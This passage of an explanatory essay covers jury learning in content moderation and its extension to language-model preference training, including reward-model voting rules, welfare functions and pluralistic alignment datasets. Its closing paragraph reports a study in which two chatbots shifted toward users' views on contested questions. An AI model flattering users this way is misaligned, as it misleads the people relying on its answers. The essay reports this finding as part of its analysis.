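That effect might be small for two of the three traits on the form. Kumar and colleagues found no significant gap by gender and only a small one for racial and ethnic minorities, whose odds of flagging a comment were 1.13 times as high. If White annotators flag a comment 50% of the time, minority annotators would flag it about 53% of the time. Raising the non-White share of a jury from 26% to 75% would then add about 1.5 percentage points to the toxic vote, which would change the verdict on few comments. This estimate is rough because the survey averaged over many topics and grouped all minorities together. The effect could be much larger on comments about race. I would therefore treat 13.6% as the effect of adopting the whole system.

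 The share that comes from choosing jurors is unknown.

### Who controls the jury

Under jury learning, three dissenters on a jury of twelve still lose a majority vote, as they would in an ordinary dataset. Gordon and colleagues accept this because a classifier has to reach one decision. They aim to make the choice of majority explicit, and a group that is a minority in the dataset can become a majority on the jury. Protecting people who are still a minority on the jury would require a different rule for combining scores, known as a welfare function.

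The deployer can also abuse the choice of jury. Gordon conceded to VentureBeat that a malicious or careless data scientist could leave out underrepresented voices, and the paper says that a jury of racists will produce a racist classifier. As a remedy, it recommends that organisations publish their jury compositions and let anyone try other juries in a public version of the interface. The paper compares the resulting arguments to a Batson challenge, in which a party to a US court case objects that the other side removed jurors for impermissible reasons.

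The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, since a judge can uphold a Batson challenge but nobody can force a platform to change its jury. Even so, publishing the jury's composition gives critics something specific to object to, which they rarely have with a classifier trained on aggregated labels.

Openness may not persuade people who dislike the result. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found that whether people agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than the process behind it did. People also saw expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms.

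### Groups standing in for people

Reserving jury seats by demographic group can lead to the ecological fallacy, or inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models individuals, draws different members of a group each time, and shows where each juror falls within the group's range of opinion. They acknowledge that reducing this information to one verdict still carries some risk.

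Their reply works better for the display than for the verdict. When jurors give ratings, the median of 100 draws is usually very close to the average for the chosen mix of groups. So reserving a seat for a woman has almost exactly the same effect on the verdict as adding the average woman's predicted rating. Disagreement among women widens the spread across juries but barely changes the verdict. A deployer can reduce the problem by choosing particular people, or by reserving seats for people with relevant experience, such as having been a target of toxic content.

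Narrower descriptions fit people better, but fewer annotators match them. The options for gender, race and politics in the moderator study allow 112 combinations, and some are rare. Only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in the test set were Hispanic conservative men. If a group is too small, the interface rejects it and prompts the deployer to collect more data. The researchers dropped an average of 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions for this reason. The jury can therefore also lack the people an aggregated classifier is most likely to overlook. Broad categories avoid the shortage, but Munir and colleagues criticise annotation research for reducing complex identities to binary or coarse racial labels.

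Rare combinations of traits also make annotators easier to identify. Selecting a jury may require knowing someone's sexual orientation, and an attacker could link that answer to other records. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about this risk and studying differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The public interface they call for would make the problem worse, because it shows each juror's background and past ratings. A platform could publish the seat allocation and the spread of verdicts while keeping individual profiles private.

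### Blame and deliberation

A platform might use a jury to avoid taking a position, then blame the jurors if removing a comment proves unpopular. The jurors would be the wrong people to blame, because they never saw the comment and a model only predicted how they would rate it. Gordon and colleagues say that the organisation remains responsible for its classifier. They leave open who should choose the jury, which comments it should judge, and how much weight its verdict should have relative to a human moderator's opinion. A platform that doesn't settle these questions in advance will find it easier to shift the blame.

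Members of a real jury also talk to each other, so one can point out that a comment quotes a song, and others can change their minds. Predicted jurors can't do this. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only group voting and juror selection from the courtroom. Gordon told VentureBeat that the team was considering letting jurors give reasons. A generated reason could help a moderator understand a vote, but it wouldn't be evidence that the annotator holds that view.

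Predictions can also help decide when people should confer. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Reddit that predicts how each moderator on a team would vote and recommends a human panel when the predicted votes are split. In a simulation on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending every case. On a smaller dataset, in which crowdworkers applied a real rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView, a similar result required sending 60% of cases.

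Moderators from other communities then tried the system on real cases from that forum. They liked having an organised way to consult other moderators, but Koshy and colleagues warn that voting could replace discussion. One participant wanted to be able to argue the case with the others after losing a vote.

### Use since 2022

The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022) reported that the researchers hoped to deploy jury learning soon on platforms like Reddit and Discord. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report that any platform has done so.

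Reddit has since taken a different approach with its Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rules, according to Horne (2026) in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. Moderators decide whether the tool flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later that year.

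Rules Hub resembles the prescriptive labelling that Röttger and colleagues describe, which suits a detailed rule better than a jury does. For a rule as vague as "be civil", the label depends on whatever idea of civility is built into the model, and the moderators haven't chosen whose idea that is.

Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Kumar and colleagues compared with their annotators, will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The 2022 study did not compare jury learning with a language model applying written rules, and platforms considering jury learning now would need that comparison.

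## Applying juries to language models

Companies also use people's judgements to train language models. In preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The company trains a reward model on many such choices to score answers, then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly.

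Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a prediction of who wins:

P(a beats b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

Here r is the score, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The formula doesn't include the person choosing. If 73% of people firmly prefer a and 27% firmly prefer b, the fitted scores are the same as if everyone preferred a and clicked the wrong button 27% of the time. A classifier trained on aggregated labels loses dissent in much the same way.

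### What a pooled reward model favours

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the pooled scores rank answers by their Borda count rather than by majority vote. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Suppose five annotators compare three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

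| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer A beats each rival by three votes to two, but answer B has the highest Borda count because nobody ranks it last. A pooled reward model would therefore favour B. Pooling can protect a minority from an answer it strongly dislikes, but it can also favour bland answers over ones that many people love and some hate.

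The outcome also depends on which answers annotators see. Without C, A would beat B three to two. Adding C makes B the winner because all five annotators rank C just below B, as they might if C were a clumsy paraphrase of B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models produce many such near-copies. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but someone still has to define when two answers are close.

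Annotators can exploit the rule too. If A's three supporters falsely rank B last, A wins with 60%, ahead of C on 50% and B on 40%.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins, so A comes first. This data preparation step can therefore change which answer the model learns to give.

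The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. In a real reward model, changing one answer's score affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which such a model scores one answer above another that every annotator considers better.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including the information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against including it. The researchers proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

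Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the unsafe answer higher on 25.1% of prompts written to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Judging answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The range doesn't show who disagrees, so a developer can't use it to choose a jury.

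### Jurors who score answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, brought jury learning into pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design AI systems for people whose values differ. Mitchell Gordon is one of the co-authors. They describe three kinds of pluralistic model:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question.
- A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective someone specifies.
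- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

Preference training may work against distributional pluralism. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, an older open model, matched US survey answers less closely than the original did. Its distance from the human answers was 0.53, compared with 0.37 before tuning, where 0 is a perfect match.

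Juries appear in a separate proposal for testing models, which Sorensen and colleagues call a jury-pluralistic benchmark. Each juror gives an answer a score, and a welfare function combines the scores into one number. The researchers cite jury learning as a way to model each juror separately, though they would prefer real people to check the final evaluation. (Research on panels of AI judges also uses the word "jury", as in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), but those panels represent models and not people.)

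Sorensen and colleagues give a family of welfare functions with one adjustable setting, α. For n jurors with scores j₁ to jₙ,

w = ( (1/n) Σ jᵢ¹⁻ᵅ )^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. At α = 1 it would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) replaces it. Raising α gives low scores more influence, until only the lowest score matters. Suppose three jurors give answer A scores of 9, 9 and 1, and answer B scores of 6, 6 and 5.

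| Welfare function | α | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 6.33 | 5.67 | A |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 4.33 | 5.65 | B |
| Worst-off juror | ∞ | 1 | 5 | B |

The jurors and their opinions are the same in every row, but the winner changes just below α = 0.4. Nothing about the jurors determines whether α should be above or below that point, so whoever chooses the jury must also choose how to combine its scores. Gordon and colleagues average the scores, which corresponds to α = 0. An organisation that publishes its jury's composition should also publish its welfare function.

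Every option has a drawback. Sorensen and colleagues warn that majority rules can let a majority tyrannise everyone else, and that averages can give fanatics too much influence. The worst-off rule lets one juror with extreme tastes block an answer that everyone else likes.

### When one juror's 5 is another's 10

These calculations assume that a score means the same thing whoever gives it. Suppose the third juror is a harsh marker, whose 1 and 5 would be a 2 and a 10 on the other jurors' scale. Then B also has the higher plain average, by 7.33 to 6.67. Doubling one juror's scores doesn't change which option has the higher geometric mean, but adding a constant to them can. The reverse is true of the average, and real people's scores can differ in both ways.

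Scores inferred from comparisons are even harder to combine. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. The size of the gap reflects how consistently a person chooses, so averaging these scores would give more consistent annotators more influence, even if everyone cared equally about the result.

A company that collects only one comparison from each person can't apply a rule that protects the worst-off. If an answer wins half its comparisons, the company can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or two camps hold strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under fairly mild assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

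### A jury that picks the answer

One way around incomparable scores is to use only each juror's ranking. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a system that does this each time a language model answers. It resembles jury learning, but Freedman draws on research into reward models and voting and does not cite the 2022 paper. The system works as follows:

1. Developers use many people's comparisons to learn a few shared reward functions, each of which scores answers differently.
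2. They give each person a list of weights, one per shared function. A person's score for an answer is the weighted sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ, where v₁ to vₖ are the shared functions' scores.
3. The language model writes several candidate answers, the jurors' reward models rank them, and a voting rule selects the winner.
4. As values change, developers collect a small set of comparisons from new people, fit only their weights, and add them to the pool of jurors.

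Adding a juror takes little new data because the shared functions stay fixed. Freedman cites a finding that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a person's weights.

Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to the jurors' next choices. Adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result. In the five-annotator example, instant runoff selects A with or without C.

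To test the system, Freedman simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The shared functions were six moral concerns fixed by hand: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman also wrote each century's profile by hand. For example, 16th-century traditionalists had a high weight on authority and a negative one on equality. The system estimated each simulated person's weights from 20 comparisons that person made. The estimated reward models ranked 86% to 91% of new answer pairs the same way as the true ones.

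Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions. The mixed jury had ten members from each century. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and compared instant runoff with Borda, Copeland and plurality, which counts only first choices. The table lists the answers that won most often.

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
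| Should women have the same rights as men? | No | Votes for women, in lawful stages | Yes, without conditions | Plurality and runoff: no. Borda and Copeland: votes in stages |
| Should the husband head a lifelong marriage? | Yes, he governs | Yes, but he should listen | No (Borda chose a different "no") | Plurality and runoff: he governs. Borda and Copeland: he should listen |
| Should the state punish witchcraft? | Yes | Yes | No (the rules split between two versions) | Yes |

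All four rules chose the same answer in seven of the nine single-century cases, but in only one of the three mixed cases. In the other two, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda and Copeland chose the 20th-century jury's more moderate answer. Results also varied with the draw. On marriage, the mixed jury's most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of the time.

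The differences between centuries are weak evidence about history. As Freedman acknowledges, when a jury's members are alike, its choice is largely built into their profiles. The simulated 20th-century jury even voted to punish witches. Its members had weights for moral concerns but no way to represent the belief that witchcraft isn't real. The result about voting rules is more useful because it shows that the rule can decide the outcome when jurors disagree, though three questions are too few to show how often that happens.

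Freedman also calculates how closely a changing jury can follow the public's changing values. If values move by at most δ per period and the pool keeps jurors from the last ω periods, jurors from earlier periods add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury's values and the public's, or 2δ when ω is 5. Keeping jurors for more periods makes the pool larger but its views more dated. Errors in sampling jurors and estimating their weights also contribute to the gap. Even when the gap is small, the jury can reach the wrong answer, because a few changed rankings can reverse a close vote.

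The jury can choose only from the answers the model proposes. Freedman sees this division of power as a safeguard, because to manipulate the outcome, a model would have to persuade many different jurors. But if the model doesn't propose the answer a group would prefer, giving that group more seats on the jury won't get that answer chosen.

### Learning real people's preferences

Real preference datasets contain much less data than a jury needs. Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping similar jurors to reduce the amount needed, but this reintroduces the ecological fallacy. One of the best sources is PRISM, a 2024 dataset that links participants' ratings of chatbot answers to their backgrounds and stated values. According to *PEARL* (2026), it is the only public dataset in which the same person rates several answers to one prompt on a numerical scale and also completes a survey of preferences.

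*One Adapts to Any* (2026), a study of personalised reward models, used data from 1,287 PRISM participants, with an average of six conversations each. Its other dataset, which compared summaries of Reddit posts, had only 40 annotators after filtering, but about 3,750 comparisons from each. A developer could choose a varied jury from PRISM but would know little about each juror. With the Reddit data, the developer would know each juror well but have only 40 people to choose from.

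Predictions from so little data can be poor. *EXACT* (2026) includes a test on PRISM, where people made an average of about 19.5 comparisons each. As a baseline, the researchers trained a separate reward model adapter for each person. With three base models, these adapters predicted people's choices correctly 49.6%, 54.8% and 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shared reward functions like Freedman's should need less data per person, but Freedman supplied them in advance, so the simulation doesn't show how well developers could learn them from real comparisons.

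A jury needs further checks even if its overall results look right. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall share correctly, at 50%. But if nine of twelve jury seats go to the first group, the option should get 65% support on average, while the model predicts 35%, which reverses the verdict.

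Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works available by October 14, 2026. Only 29 both stated a kind of pluralism and tied it to evidence about a real population or group. They found 4 attempts at Overton pluralism, 16 at steerable pluralism and 18 at distributional pluralism, counting some papers more than once. They treat improving people's welfare as a separate goal from representing their disagreement. A jury that selects one winning answer may serve its members well and still hide their disagreement from the user.

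### Which public a chatbot should serve

Choosing a jury is harder for a general-purpose chatbot than for a forum, where the moderator can name the community whose views should count. A chatbot has users in many countries, and its developer has to decide whether the jury should represent those users, the people affected by the chatbot's answers, or someone else. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers often give only partial reasons, or none, in their technical reports for how they choose annotators and combine their judgements.

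The choice of whose judgements to use can affect even a model's tone. *PRISM-X* (2026) cites a finding that Reddit users reward informal answers while PRISM's participants mark them down. It also describes Community Alignment, a newer dataset with 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries. Those samples are a better starting point than Reddit users, but a developer still has to decide whether to weight the countries equally, by population or in some other way. Wu and Bodhwani warn that under equal weighting, splitting one group into two can increase its influence even if nobody's views change.

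A well-chosen jury also doesn't control what happens later in a conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a chatbot can reflect many views across its users and still agree with whatever each user says. In a small test of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions and did poorly at changing position for good reasons. Developers using a jury would therefore need to test the jury's chosen answers over several turns, including after a user objects.
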